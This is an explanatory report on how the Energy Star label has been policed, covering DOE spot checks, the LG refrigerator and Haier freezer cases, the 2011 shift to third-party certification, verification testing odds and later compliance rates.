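DOE's spot check found far more failures than the inspector general's tests of electronics, even with a 5 percent allowance. Most of the difference is probably due to the products tested. A labelled refrigerator had to use at least 20 percent less energy than the federal minimum standard allowed, which is a demanding target for a large appliance, while the monitors in the inspector general's sample easily met theirs.

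Failures were concentrated in certain types of product. Four of the seven chest freezers failed the spot check, but none of the seven upright freezers did. Four of nine top-loading washers failed, compared with two of 30 front-loaders, and most of the washer failures were due only to excess water use. The worst results were well beyond what normal variation could explain. Two refrigerators were more than 150 percent worse than the specification, and both missed the federal minimum standard, as did one freezer.

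DOE noted that spot checks in other countries had failure rates of around 15 percent, and concluded that its own rate was similar. It acknowledged that the programs were not directly comparable, because many relied on field data. Even if the comparison holds, it shows only that Energy Star's failure rate was typical.

### Why did the water heaters pass?

None of the 19 water heaters failed the spot check. The Air-Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute, the industry's trade body, credited its own certification program. Its president, Stephen Yurek, told ACHR News (2012) that DOE should rely on the program to check compliance and focus instead on products without a long history of industry certification.

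If Yurek is right, this is evidence for outside certification from within the old system. The other appliances failed the spot check 20 percent of the time. At that rate, all 19 models would pass only 1 to 2 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Yurek was promoting a program that his own organization ran. The comparison also involves different products, and gas water heaters may have been easier to rate accurately or may have exceeded the requirements by a wider margin.

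The result itself is also uncertain. In September 2010, Karney reported that two of the eight storage water heaters DOE had tested needed further action. DOE's final results again counted eight storage water heaters but none that needed further action, and DOE did not explain the change. It may have corrected an error or found a fault in the tests. If the two failures were real, 11 percent of the 19 water heaters failed, and that sample is too small to distinguish 11 percent reliably from 20 percent. The water heaters are therefore suggestive but weak evidence for industry certification.

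### LG's refrigerators and the ice maker

The best-documented case of a labelled product using more energy than its maker claimed began with a disagreement over one word. Much of this account comes from the Department of Energy's *Defendants' Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff LG Electronics' Motion* (2009), which presents the government's side of a lawsuit.

DOE's test for refrigerators relied on an industry standard from 1979, which said that automatic ice makers "are to be inoperative during the test". LG, the Korean electronics company, took this to mean it could switch the ice maker off. DOE held that the ice maker had to stay on without making ice, as it does when its storage bin is full. In DOE's view, the test was supposed to reproduce ordinary use, and people who buy a refrigerator with an ice maker usually leave it on.

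For years the two readings gave nearly the same result, because an idle ice maker used little electricity. That changed around 2006, when manufacturers brought out French door refrigerators with an ice dispenser in the door. These models have the freezer at the bottom, so the ice maker is in the refrigerator compartment or its door and needs cold air from below. The cold air ducts cause condensation, and many manufacturers added electric heaters to prevent it. In some designs, the heaters ran even when the ice maker was idle. A test with the ice maker switched off left out much of this energy.

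The federal minimum standard limited a typical refrigerator of this kind to 685 kilowatt-hours a year, and the Energy Star specification limited it to 548. LG told DOE in August 2008 that its model used nearly double the Energy Star limit with the ice maker on but idle. That would also put it far over the federal limit.

DOE and LG reached an agreement in November 2008. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Reaches Agreement with LG Electronics, USA, On Refrigerator Energy Matter* (2008), LG withdrew the affected models from Energy Star, including versions sold under the Kenmore brand. It offered owners a free in-home modification to reduce energy use, and payments to cover the extra electricity for up to 14 years. It also had to modify its unsold refrigerators.

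The agreement made an exception that let LG test the modified refrigerators with two heaters off, "subject to further notice by DOE". One heater was for the tube that fills the ice maker with water, and the other helped to release the ice. LG promised to use its best efforts to produce versions that qualified for Energy Star by January 2009. DOE later said it had expected the exception to last a few months.

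In the fall of 2009, independent laboratories reported that when the heaters were on, certain LG models used 20 to 35 percent more energy than LG had told consumers. Another laboratory, working for DOE, confirmed that some models missed the Energy Star specification and some missed the federal minimum standard. On November 10, DOE wrote to LG to end the exception and gave it 15 days to remove the labels. In the letter, as quoted by Courthouse News, DOE complained of an "unintended advantage in the marketplace". DOE then extended the deadline to January 2, 2010, and later to January 20, to give a court time to consider the matter.

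LG sued on December 4. Five days later, it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would let it keep the labels while the case continued. LG argued that DOE had changed the test without the public notice and chance to comment that the law required, and had taken away the label without due process. DOE replied that the test had never changed and that it had only withdrawn a temporary exception by letter, as the agreement allowed.

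In *LG Electronics U.S.A. v. Department of Energy*, District Judge John Bates (2010) denied LG's request on January 18, 2010, in an order that affected about 40,000 refrigerators. He rejected LG's argument that the 2008 agreement had created an industry standard or should cover its other refrigerators, according to JD Journal's *Court Rejects LG Electronics Sticker Arguments* (2010), and was not persuaded that the company would suffer irreparable harm to its reputation. The Department of Energy (DOE) announced that the court had upheld its decision, but the judge had decided only that LG could not keep the labels in the meantime. LG said it would comply but still believed it had followed the correct procedure. In November 2015, seven years after the original agreement, LG was still making yearly payments to owners, and it and DOE agreed to change the terms.

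### Did LG cheat?

LG denied trying to pass off inefficient refrigerators as efficient ones and blamed inconsistent test procedures, according to Inside Climate News' *Energy Star Steps Up*. Some evidence supports its complaint about inconsistency. In September 2008, a DOE slide at a public meeting described the test as taking place with the ice maker "turned off". When DOE announced the agreement two months later, it said that LG had followed "a common approach" to the procedure and that the error was a failure to set the ice storage bin to its coldest temperature. DOE was also talking to other makers of similar refrigerators, according to Architect's *LG French-Door Refrigerators Suspended from Energy Star Program*. By December 2009, however, DOE was telling the court that its reading had always been the same and that most manufacturers in the trade association shared it, relying for the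 second claim on Whirlpool, one of LG's competitors.

There is also evidence against LG. A DOE official corrected the slide as soon as it appeared, and LG's representatives were at the meeting. LG knew DOE's position when it signed the agreement in November 2008, whatever it had believed before. Its later refrigerators benefited from an exception DOE had granted, but LG kept using the exception long after January 2009, the target date for models that would qualify.

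This does not show whether LG meant to mislead anyone. Its engineers could have read the word "inoperative" in good faith, and the reading that favoured LG was also the simpler one. Under self-certification, nobody outside the company had to approve that reading before LG used the Energy Star label.

### Haier's freezers

In 2009, Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, tested two samples of a freezer made by Haier, a Chinese appliance company. Consumers Union (2010) told DOE that neither reached 0°F in the energy tests and both used 70 percent more energy than the EnergyGuide label stated. The freezer carried an Energy Star label but used more energy than the federal minimum standard allowed.

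DOE investigated, and Haier traced the problem to a malformed part. On January 7, 2010, the two sides signed a consent decree, a legally binding settlement. DOE's *Haier America* (2010) summarizes its terms. Haier stopped selling the model, paid $150,000 to the US Treasury, and agreed to contact customers, repair the freezers for free and extend the warranties. It also volunteered that three other models had the same defect.

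DOE's summary credits its pilot testing program with finding the fault. That seems inconsistent with the dates, because DOE began the pilot in 2010 and announced it in March, more than two months after the decree. Consumers Union had published its results the year before and said the decree confirmed them.

### Who found the problems

The known cases allow a rough check on how well officials' reliance on competitors worked.

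| Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| LG refrigerators, 2008 | Complaints from competitors; a *Consumer Reports* test also found that they used twice the energy claimed |
| LG refrigerators, 2009 | Reports from independent laboratories, confirmed by a DOE test |
| Haier freezer, 2009 | A test by Consumers Union, then a DOE investigation |
| Three more Haier freezers | Haier's own disclosure |
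| 34 models of compact fluorescent bulb, 2010 | Tests of bulbs bought off the shelf |
| 44 appliances in DOE's pilot | DOE's random purchases |

Competitors deserve credit for exposing the LG case, as GAO confirmed. But this type of refrigerator had been on the market for about two years before DOE heard of the problem, and the labels stayed on for another year and a half.

DOE's pilot is stronger evidence that policing by competitors was not enough. Refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners come from large manufacturers with the equipment to test each other's products. If these companies had regularly reported false claims and DOE had acted on the reports, a random sample would have contained few failures, but about one in ten products failed. The failing products still carried the label, perhaps because competitors missed the failures or noticed them and kept quiet.

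The evidence for each problem in the table came from someone who measured a product, or from a company that already knew about a defect in its own product. Officials did not discover any of these problems by reviewing a manufacturer's application.

The light bulbs show that tests before a product goes on sale can miss failures. In January 2010, DOE took the label from 34 models by 25 manufacturers because the bulbs did not last as long as the specification required, according to NRDC, an environmental group. DOE had rejected GAO's fictitious bulb because it came without results from an accredited laboratory, but the real bulbs that burned out too soon had met that requirement. Judging how common this was would require knowing how many models DOE tested.

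### An invented claim, a faulty part and a product tuned to the test

Different problems can cause a labelled product to use more energy than its maker claims, and self-certification deals with some of them better than others.

A company may invent the figure, as GAO's investigators did. An outside certifier that demanded a test on a real unit would stop most such attempts. But once the product is on sale, a single competent test is enough to expose an invented figure.

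A production fault can make products fail even when the original test was accurate. Haier may well have had an accurate test result for a sound freezer and then sold freezers with a malformed part. Testing before sale, whether by Haier or a third party, would probably not have caught this, because the unit tested may not have had the defect. Buying products later and testing them again can catch such faults. The manufacturer also has reasons to cooperate once it knows, because a freezer that doesn't get cold enough brings complaints and warranty claims. Haier repaired its freezers and reported three other models that nobody had asked about.

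A product tuned to the test achieves its claimed figure only under test conditions. Its maker might design the controls to behave differently during a test, or choose the most favourable reading of an unclear instruction. GAO noted that *Consumer Reports* and DOE's inspector general had found that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy test results. Consumers Union objected to a test condition that would have left a puddle of melted ice on the floor of a real kitchen. Whatever LG intended, its refrigerators also met their claimed figures only under test conditions, because their energy use depended on a switch that households would normally leave on.

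An outside check before sale makes the most difference against invented claims, such as those behind GAO's 15 approvals, but self-certification deals worst with products tuned to the test, because the safeguards behind it also fail. A competitor or laboratory that reads the test procedure the same way will get the same figure as the manufacturer. The threat of prosecution has little force, since the person who signs the form can sincerely believe the figure is correct. Unlike Haier, the manufacturer also has no defect to admit and has a good deal to defend. Haier settled within about a year of the published test, while LG's case went to court and lasted from the summer of 2008 until January 2010.

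An independent certifier would not necessarily have solved this, because it might have read "inoperative" as LG did, confirming LG's figures and making them look more reliable. But a certifier gains nothing from the favourable reading and can apply one interpretation to every manufacturer. It also has a reason to ask DOE about unclear wording before the product goes on sale. Under self-certification, LG could choose the interpretation itself, and DOE learned of that choice only when competitors complained.

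## How does a product earn the label since 2011?

Since January 1, 2011, a new product has needed independent certification to earn the Energy Star label, and manufacturers can no longer decide for themselves that it qualifies. A government-recognized laboratory, which may belong to the manufacturer, must test the product. An independent certification body must then review the results and confirm that the product meets the specification. These requirements apply to every labelled product, according to ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification*, the program's current statement of the rule.

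### How the agencies changed the rule

EPA and DOE committed to more testing in their agreement of September 30, 2009. GAO reviewed the reform two years later and found that the agreement required manufacturers to have every product tested in an accredited laboratory, and to send EPA the results, before using the label. The agreement did not specify requirements for third-party testing, so EPA had to work out the details. ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification Documentation (Archives)* collects the drafts, comments and presentations, and gives many of the dates.

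| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2009 | EPA and DOE sign their agreement |
| November 12, 2009 | EPA prepares a "third-party" presentation for companies and other interested groups |
| December 2009 | EPA publishes a plan for independent testing |
| March 26, 2010 | GAO's covert test becomes public; EPA holds its first conference call on third-party certification |
| April 2010 | EPA and DOE announce changes to strengthen the program |
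| June 30, 2010 | EPA issues final requirements for accreditation bodies and laboratories |
| August 23, 2010 | EPA issues final requirements for certification bodies |
| Late October 2010 | EPA issues revised specifications and partner commitments |
| November 30, 2010 | Deadline for partners to accept the new terms |
| January 1, 2011 | Third-party certification begins |
| February 3, 2011 | EPA issues instructions for products already on the list |

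EPA worked fast in 2010, giving companies 11 days to comment on the draft requirements for accreditation bodies and another 11 days for those covering laboratories. The rules for certification bodies went through two drafts in under three months. Whirlpool, Sony, Xerox and IBM were among the companies that commented on the new product specifications. Manufacturers that wanted to stay in the program had to sign up again, and EPA officials told GAO that they did not track how many declined.

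### Did the covert test cause the change?

EPA and DOE's agreement came before GAO's covert test, so the test did not give them the idea for the changes. GAO wrote in 2011 that the two agencies had been "finalizing plans" for the changes when its earlier report came out. This is good evidence because GAO had an incentive to claim credit for the reform.

The test probably hastened the change. Gina McCarthy, who signed EPA's reply to the 2011 review, wrote that the agency had built the certification system in "just over nine months". Counting back from January 1, 2011, that puts the start in late March 2010, when GAO's report appeared. EPA held its first conference call the day the report came out, and webinars on individual products followed until April 6. The agency must have prepared the call beforehand, but it had seen GAO's findings before publication and could have timed the call to answer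 them. According to ACHR News, the agencies announced their wider changes by April 26. Their new requirement for a complete laboratory report closed the easiest route for a false claim while EPA wrote the permanent rules.

It is harder to tell whether EPA would have required an outside certifier without the covert test. Under the 2009 agreement, as GAO described it, manufacturers would have sent their laboratory results to EPA, which could have gone on approving products itself. By the March call, EPA was presenting a system in which private certifiers approved products. The November 2009 presentation already had "third-party" in its title, but that could have meant either outside testing or outside certification. The covert test may therefore have made the reform stricter as well as faster.

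EPA did not describe the reform as a response to widespread cheating. Eamon Monahan, an analyst at the agency, told ACHR News in September 2010 that the program did not need "a lot of cleaning up", but that a self-certified label was hard to justify. He expected the lists of qualified products to change little. DOE's pilot tests of appliances, then under way, were less reassuring.

### Products already on the list

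EPA let manufacturers keep existing products in the program without requalifying them at once. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the New World of ENERGY STAR*, companies had until March 31, 2011 to give a certification body a list of the qualified products they wanted to keep. The certification body would then include those products in its yearly tests of models on the market. The article's author, John Sabelli, worked for Intertek, which tests and certifies products for manufacturers.

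An older product could keep the label without certification until EPA's next revision of the specification for its category took effect. EPA planned to review all its specifications by 2013, so the change would take about two years to reach every category. Products in categories due for a revision in 2011 or 2012 did not have to join the yearly tests, because they would soon have to qualify again.

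During those two years, stores could sell self-certified and certified products with the same label. EPA had received certified data on about 10,000 new products by May 2011, while the program had listed over 40,000 models in 2009, so most labelled models on sale that spring had probably qualified under the old system.

### Who vouches for whom

Sabelli compared the new system to electrical safety listing in North America, where manufacturers already relied on outside testing and certification. The new system depends on several organizations, each of which checks another.

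Accreditation bodies assess laboratories and certifiers against standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its staff, equipment and methods can produce valid results and that its testers are free from improper pressure. ISO/IEC 17065, which replaced Guide 65, requires a certifier to treat applicants without discrimination, remain independent of whoever supplies the test data, and make impartial decisions for which it takes responsibility. Accreditation bodies must themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011.

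An accreditation body assesses whether an organization, such as a testing laboratory, is competent, but it does not check the laboratory's figures for any particular refrigerator. To certify the refrigerator, a certification body must review those figures in the test report, usually without testing the refrigerator itself.

The government oversees this arrangement because it owns the label. Every accreditation body, certifier and laboratory needs EPA's recognition before its work counts for Energy Star, although a certifier may enrol manufacturers' laboratories under EPA's rules. EPA also sets the requirements that products must meet. In 2012 the American National Standards Institute, an accreditation body, confirmed in a letter that Guide 65 allowed EPA to set them.

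A certifier cannot relax the specification for a client. Under EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015), it must also send EPA any question about the specification or the test method and follow EPA's answer. That rule addresses a weakness that the LG case exposed, but it helps only if the certifier notices that the wording is unclear.

By 2011, EPA had recognized 27 accreditation bodies, 20 certification bodies and more than 350 laboratories. In a 2025 paperwork filing, it still counted about 20 certification bodies, which together certify some 13,000 products a year, or about 650 each. EPA estimated that its own staff time for the activities in the filing costs about $621,000 a year. That covers applications to join the program and reviews of failed products as well as certification data, so private organizations now do most of the checking of products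 before sale.

DOE is due to take over EPA's position under the agreement that DOE and EPA (2026) signed in March, which replaces their 2009 agreement. EPA expects to finish transferring the trademark, program leadership and databases by July 2027. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the transition plan deals separately with knowledge, legal arrangements, and data and systems. The legal work matters for certification because some existing agreements are with EPA alone and would need changes, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

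### From application to certificate

Certifiers work from EPA's *Standard Operating Procedure for Certification and Verification of Products* (2025), which includes a checklist of nearly 40 questions to answer before certifying a model.

The company first signs a partnership agreement, as it did under the old system, and then a contract with a certification body. The certifier looks up the company's identification number in the program's database. It confirms that the company owns the brand, or has EPA's approval to use it under licence, and that its status in the program allows certification. The company must also name someone who will help arrange tests after the refrigerator goes on sale. An outside firm can handle the paperwork, but the brand owner must still cooperate with those tests.

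A recognized laboratory then tests the refrigerator by the method in the specification. EPA recognizes laboratories by product category, so approval to test televisions does not allow a laboratory to test refrigerators. Because refrigerators have a federal minimum standard, the company must base the model's efficiency rating on tests of at least two units, even if it uses a single unit to qualify for Energy Star. GAO found in 2011 that one test was generally enough for products without a federal standard, such as computers.

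The laboratory's report has to contain much more than the old form did:

- the model number, the dates of the tests and the version of the test method;
- the temperature, humidity and other conditions during testing;
- a description and photographs that identify every unit tested;
- the names and signatures of the engineers who ran the tests, and of any witnesses.

The test report must identify the model the laboratory tested, and nobody may later change the model number on it. The certifier then checks the calculations, applies EPA's rounding rules and compares the results with the specification. The company may publish a worse figure than the laboratory measured, but not a better one. If the specification allows 400 kilowatt-hours a year and a refrigerator used 385 in the laboratory, the company may list it at 390 but not at 375.

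When a product cannot follow the standard test exactly, DOE can grant a waiver that sets special conditions. The certifier must obtain the notice of the waiver in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and check that the laboratory ran the test before the waiver expired. A published waiver with an expiry date leaves less room for dispute than the open-ended exception DOE gave LG.

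### Families, copies and calculations

Some specifications allow a company to test a representative model and certify variations of the same design with it as a *product family*, so a certified model may not have been tested itself. The company has to explain how the models differ and supply evidence that all of them meet the specification. The certifier must verify that the models belong together under EPA's definition and that the representative model is suitable. All the models in the family then receive the same certification number. This avoids testing a dozen nearly identical refrigerators, but it makes the certifier's judgement about the family as important as the test.

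A company can use an existing report for a rebranded product if it documents that the product is identical to the tested model apart from the name and number. For some products under federal standards, DOE also allows a manufacturer to calculate efficiency by an approved method instead of measuring each model. If a certifier selects one of these models for testing after sale, the test must be physical.

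### How the result reaches the government

If the refrigerator passes, the certification body issues a notice of certification. Sabelli wrote that a manufacturer could use the label as soon as it had this notice. A labelled product can therefore still reach a shop before EPA lists it, as in the old system, but now someone outside the company has already reviewed the evidence.

The certifier sends the product's data to the government through an electronic system called the Qualified Product Exchange. For a product family, the submission includes every model in the family. Software checks the data and confirms the credentials of the organizations involved before the product enters the Energy Star database. EPA updates the public list daily.

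EPA's part in this is still largely automatic, as it was when the online tool accepted GAO's alarm clock. That tool used only the manufacturer's own figures, while the present software receives figures that a certifier has checked against a laboratory report. The software cannot correct a certifier's mistake if the wrong figure looks plausible.

Certifiers must also tell EPA which products they found ineligible. EPA lists these products, and other certifiers must check the list, which makes it harder for a company to take a rejected product to a second certifier without disclosing the rejection. A listed product can still qualify later, but the new certifier must find out why it was rejected and make sure the company has dealt with the problem.

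Certification bodies keep each test report for at least five years, or for as long as the certificate lasts if that is longer. EPA may examine the reports and audit the certification bodies' work. Certification bodies also retest a share of their certified models every year.

Some evidence points to the delays that EPA had feared when it chose self-certification. Of the 23 manufacturers that GAO surveyed in 2011, 13 said qualifying a product took longer than before, and seven saw no difference. The sample was too small to represent all manufacturers, and only nine of the companies had submitted a product under the new rules. Sabelli advised manufacturers to look for a certifier that could finish within 24 hours, although this advice also promoted companies like his own.

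### When the manufacturer runs the first test

Third-party certification requires only the certifier to be independent of the manufacturer, so the manufacturer can test the product in its own laboratory. In its 2025 filing, EPA describes the option of using an in-house laboratory as a convenience for small businesses.

A manufacturer's laboratory can obtain accreditation in the same way as an independent one. If it is not accredited, a certification body can assess it and accept its results under one of two arrangements.

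In a *witnessed* laboratory, the manufacturer's employees run the test while a witness from the certification body is present. The witness must supervise all the critical parts of the test, watch the final data being recorded, and know the test method well enough to notice a mistake.

In a *supervised* laboratory, the certifier witnesses tests at first but may attend fewer as it gains confidence in the laboratory. The manufacturer can then test products without an outside observer. The certifier must visit at least once a year to audit the laboratory's procedures, observe a test and review reports in progress. A laboratory that already has EPA's recognition can join only as a supervised laboratory, because its accreditation makes constant witnessing unnecessary.

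| Laboratory | Who assesses its competence | Is the certifier present during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and accredited | Accreditation body | Not required |
| Manufacturer's own, accredited | Accreditation body | Not required |
| Manufacturer's own, witnessed | Certification body | Yes |
| Manufacturer's own, supervised | Certification body, with a visit at least once a year | At first, then less often |

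EPA's conditions for certifiers require their staff to witness the test only at witnessed laboratories, not supervised ones. Sabelli's article likewise said that supervised testing takes place without the certifier's representative. However, *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*, an early article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, stated that certifiers' staff would witness the test at both kinds of laboratory.

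Whichever arrangement it uses, the certification body must first inspect the laboratory and confirm that it meets ISO/IEC 17025. It must also look for signs that managers might influence the results by reviewing reporting lines, the original test records, and whether staff can report pressure to change a result. It may not rely on another certifier's enrolment of the same laboratory, and it takes full responsibility for the validity of the results.

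These rules make it harder to invent a result than it was under self-certification, but a manufacturer can still choose the unit for the first test. That unit often has to come from the manufacturer because a new model may not be in shops yet. EPA forbids manufacturers to choose the unit for tests done after a model goes on sale, but it has no such rule for the first test. A company could therefore send an unusually efficient refrigerator to an honest and competent laboratory, and the certifier would receive accurate results that don't represent the model as a whole.

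It is unclear how many companies use their own laboratories. All nine manufacturers in GAO's survey that had submitted a product since January 2011 had used a third-party laboratory, but the sample was small and the system was only months old at the time. EPA now expects about 24 applications a year for witnessed or supervised laboratories, so manufacturers still have a use for them.

### Would the gasoline-powered alarm clock pass today?

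EPA now accepts product data only from a certification body, so the online route through which GAO's imaginary clock got the label is closed. Applying the current checklist to the clock gives a reasonable idea of what would happen to it now, but this is inferred from written rules rather than tested.

| Check | What the certifier would find | Would it stop the clock? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner status | Possibly a genuine identification number, since EPA and DOE accepted all four of GAO's sham companies | Not reliably |
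| Type of product | A clock radio that runs on gasoline | Probably, if the certifier compares the description with the specification |
| Laboratory | No recognized laboratory has tested the clock | Yes |
| Test report | No photographs, test dates or engineers' signatures | Yes, unless the company forges them |
| Energy figures | Figures that meet the specification | No |

The laboratory test should keep the fictitious clock from earning the label, because a laboratory cannot test a product that does not exist, and without a test the certifier has no genuine report to review. The certifier would probably have doubts sooner, because it must confirm that the specification covers this kind of product and tell EPA if it does not. The clock's fuel and size should also attract attention in a photograph, even if nobody reads the description.

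The company could claim that it had tested the clock in its own laboratory, but the certification body would then have to visit and inspect that laboratory. GAO's sham companies had no premises to inspect.

A forged report would be a more serious challenge. GAO's investigators forged results for two products and invented the laboratory for one of them. The certifier should now catch an invented laboratory, because it must find the laboratory in the program's database and confirm that EPA recognizes it for the product category. But a forger could use the name of a real laboratory, which is easy to find in the directory EPA publishes.

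The outcome would then depend on where the certifier got the report. Sabelli described laboratories sending their approved reports directly to the certification body, which would defeat this forgery. EPA's checklist includes a question about whether a recognized laboratory issued the report, but no instructions for finding out. A certifier that accepted the report from the applicant and checked only the name at the top might be deceived. EPA officials made much the same mistake with GAO's room air cleaner when they took the company's word.

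There is no sign that anyone has repeated the covert test under the new system. The Congressional Research Service's history of the program lists GAO's 2010 investigation and 2011 review but no later covert test, though it covers only selected events and may have left one out. The 2011 review was not a repeat, because GAO relied on documents, interviews and a laboratory visit and submitted no false applications.

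## How are labelled products checked after they go on sale, and how many fail?

Every year, certification bodies buy a share of the labelled models on the market and test them again. This *verification testing* can catch problems that certification before sale misses, such as a production fault like Haier's or a manufacturer's choice of an unusually efficient unit for the first test. Under self-certification, EPA had tested about 160 models by the end of 2006. Certification bodies tested 2,070 in 2014 alone, according to EPA's *2015 Program Compliance CB Webinar* (2015).

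### Choosing the models

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Supplement* (2022) contains the main testing rules. At the start of each year, a certification body counts the models it has certified in each category and works out how many it must test, rounding up. A product family counts as one model, and so does a product that several companies sell under their own names, but the certification body may test any version.

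The minimum share of products that a certifier must test depends on the category. In ENERGY STAR's January 2026 list, it is 10 percent for most products, including home appliances, heating and cooling equipment, and commercial kitchen equipment, and 5 percent for nine categories, most of them electronics. A certifier responsible for 12 clothes washers must therefore test two of them.

EPA can nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certifier picks the rest at random. Utilities and manufacturers can suggest candidates to EPA. According to EPA's *LED Lamps Original Equipment Manufacturer Performance Assessment* (2022), EPA is more likely to nominate a model if its manufacturer has failed before, has repeatedly broken program rules or has little testing history, or if many rebate programs cover the product. A company can have a model excused by showing that a certifier bought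 the same model, or one from the same family, for testing in the previous year.

### The odds of catching a faulty model

If a faulty refrigerator model has a 10 percent chance of being selected for testing each year, the chance that it goes untested for three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The chance that a certifier tests it within three years is therefore about 27 percent. At the 5 percent minimum for computers and televisions, the chance is about 14 percent. These figures assume that the model stays on sale and on the list for all three years, that the certifier tests only the minimum share, and that each year's selection is independent of the last.

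The calculation also assumes that every model is equally likely to be picked, which is not true when EPA nominates models for testing. If a certifier with 100 refrigerator models must test ten and EPA nominates five, the certifier draws the other five from the remaining 95. A faulty model that nobody suspects then has a 5.3 percent chance of selection each year and about a 15 percent chance over three years, while a nominated model is almost certain to be tested.

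A company that exaggerates across its whole range is much more likely to have a faulty model tested. If it has ten faulty models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of selection in a year, the chance that a certifier picks at least one that year is about 65 percent. A failure also makes the company's other models more likely to be nominated for testing. Random testing is therefore a stronger deterrent to a large manufacturer that habitually exaggerates than to a small one with a single bad product.

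### Buying and testing the product

The certifier buys the product from shops or online retailers in the United States, usually ones that the manufacturer has identified. It may use other legitimate sellers, but not unknown websites. If the model is no longer available, the certifier looks for another in the same family. If it can't find one, it removes the model from the list and picks another from the same company. The company must also confirm that the rest of its listed models are still on sale. Companies that ignore the certifier's requests risk restrictions on their partnership.

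An independent laboratory in North America then tests the product, even if the manufacturer's own laboratory ran the first test. EPA allows exceptions for products that are made to order or too expensive to buy and ship, such as vending machines, computer servers and commercial ovens. A certifier may take these from the production line and witness the test at the manufacturer's site. For some commercial kitchen equipment, it can inspect the components instead of measuring performance, and certifiers checked 58 models this way in 2023.

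According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024), the rules for passing depend on how the product first qualified. If one test was enough to qualify it, as with products that have no federal test method, the certifier tests one unit and allows no margin for error. Computer monitors and printers also get no margin, because every unit must meet the specification individually.

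Products such as refrigerators, which manufacturers must rate on a sample of at least two units, have a more forgiving procedure. The certifier buys four units at once and tests one. If that unit misses the specification by less than 5 percent, the model passes. Otherwise, the laboratory tests the other three and compares the average of all four with a limit. For a product with a maximum energy use, the limit is the smaller of these two figures:

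- specification + 3.182 × (standard deviation ÷ √4)
- specification × 1.05

The standard deviation measures how much the four results differ from one another, and 3.182 is a statistical multiplier for samples of four. Suppose the specification allows a refrigerator 400 kilowatt-hours a year, and two invented models both average 416:

| Model | Four results | Average | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
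| Consistent | 422, 414, 416, 412 | 416 | 407 | Fails |
| Variable | 430, 424, 396, 414 | 416 | 420 | Passes |

The variable model passes because its four scattered results are weaker evidence that its true average is above 400. The 5 percent cap limits how much a manufacturer can benefit from erratic production. A refrigerator can therefore keep the label while using slightly more energy than the specification allows, but a computer cannot.

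The manufacturer does not learn the first unit's test result until the laboratory has tested all four. Buying all four at the start also allows the extra tests to go ahead if a suspect model becomes unavailable, as some did in DOE's pilot.

### What happens after a failure

The certifier must report a failure to EPA within two business days. EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018) allows the agency to drop the case if the certifier, the laboratory or the company made an administrative error, or if the product missed the specification by a trivial amount. Otherwise, EPA writes to the company that owns the brand. The company has 20 days to respond, for instance by arguing that the laboratory tested a damaged unit. If EPA rejects the argument, the company can appeal.

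Once EPA disqualifies a model, the company must at least:

- stop shipping units that carry the label;
- stop putting the label on new units;
- remove Energy Star references from its website and marketing;
- cover or remove the label on units it still controls.

According to EPA's form for these cases, the company must also report the failed test to everyone to whom it directly sold the model as certified in the last two years. EPA directs the certifier to withdraw the certificate, adds the model to a public list, and alerts utilities that have asked for updates. The company can fix the product and have it certified again, but only under a new model number, so that shoppers and utilities can tell the two versions apart.

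This is stricter than the old system, in which EPA let retailers sell labelled stock for six months after a failure. But the company does not control units that retailers have already bought, or how retailers describe them. EPA's *2020 ENERGY STAR Disqualified Products Online Assessment* (2021) reports that 307 of the 527 models EPA disqualified in 2019 were still described online as Energy Star products, on 1,351 web pages. Retailers owned 1,189 of those pages. Only 46 were on the brand owners' own websites, which those companies had promised to correct.

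EPA thought the growth of online marketplaces might explain part of the problem, and its search tools had also improved. It made 18 of the 20 brand owners with violations on their own websites correct them, and barred the other two from certifying new products until they did. But a shopper who relied on a retailer's product page could still have bought a disqualified product believing it was Energy Star certified.

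### DOE's own tests

DOE planned to continue testing after its 2010 pilot, alongside the certification bodies. Under the procedure that DOE (2011) published for comment, the department would choose models deliberately. It would favour:

- products that had recently joined the list, or used new technology;
- manufacturers and product types with earlier failures;
- models rated much better than the specification;
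- models with a waiver from the usual test procedure;
- products about which it had received credible information.

Under self-certification, a claim of performance far better than the specification required could be accepted without question, as GAO's claim for a geothermal heat pump was. Under DOE's criteria, an outstanding rating was a reason to test a product, because buyers would expect more of it.

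DOE would buy products in shops at its own expense, whereas manufacturers pay for the certifiers' tests. DOE would not let manufacturers attend its tests or inspect the units. Its testing covered only products that also had to meet federal standards, such as refrigerators, furnaces and televisions, so it could use one test to check the Energy Star specification, the federal minimum standard and the manufacturer's published rating. DOE would refer products that missed the specification to EPA, which decided whether to disqualify them.

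DOE later gave up part of this role. The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM) runs a verification program in which an independent laboratory tests 10 percent of each company's models. According to AHAM (2020), DOE had agreed not to run Energy Star verification tests on clothes washers, dishwashers, dehumidifiers, refrigerators or freezers in that program. The agreement avoided duplicate tests, but it also removed a government check on some of the products that had done badly in DOE's pilot. It did not yet cover room air conditioners, although AHAM had asked DOE to add them.

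### Compliance rates since 2011

The compliance rate is the share of tested models that EPA did not disqualify. A model that failed in the laboratory therefore counts as compliant if an error or a trivial shortfall kept EPA from disqualifying it.

| Year | Models tested | Models disqualified | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Not stated | 53 | Not stated |
| 2012 | Not stated | Not stated | 93% |
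| 2014 | 2,070 | 58 | 97% (calculated) |
| 2023 | 1,218 | 74 | 94% |

The 2011 figure is from EPA's *2011 Achievements in Brief*. The 2012 figure is from a statement by the Air-Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute, reported in Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). The 2023 results are from EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*, which summarizes that year's tests. ENERGY STAR's program integrity page still lists 2023 as the latest year.

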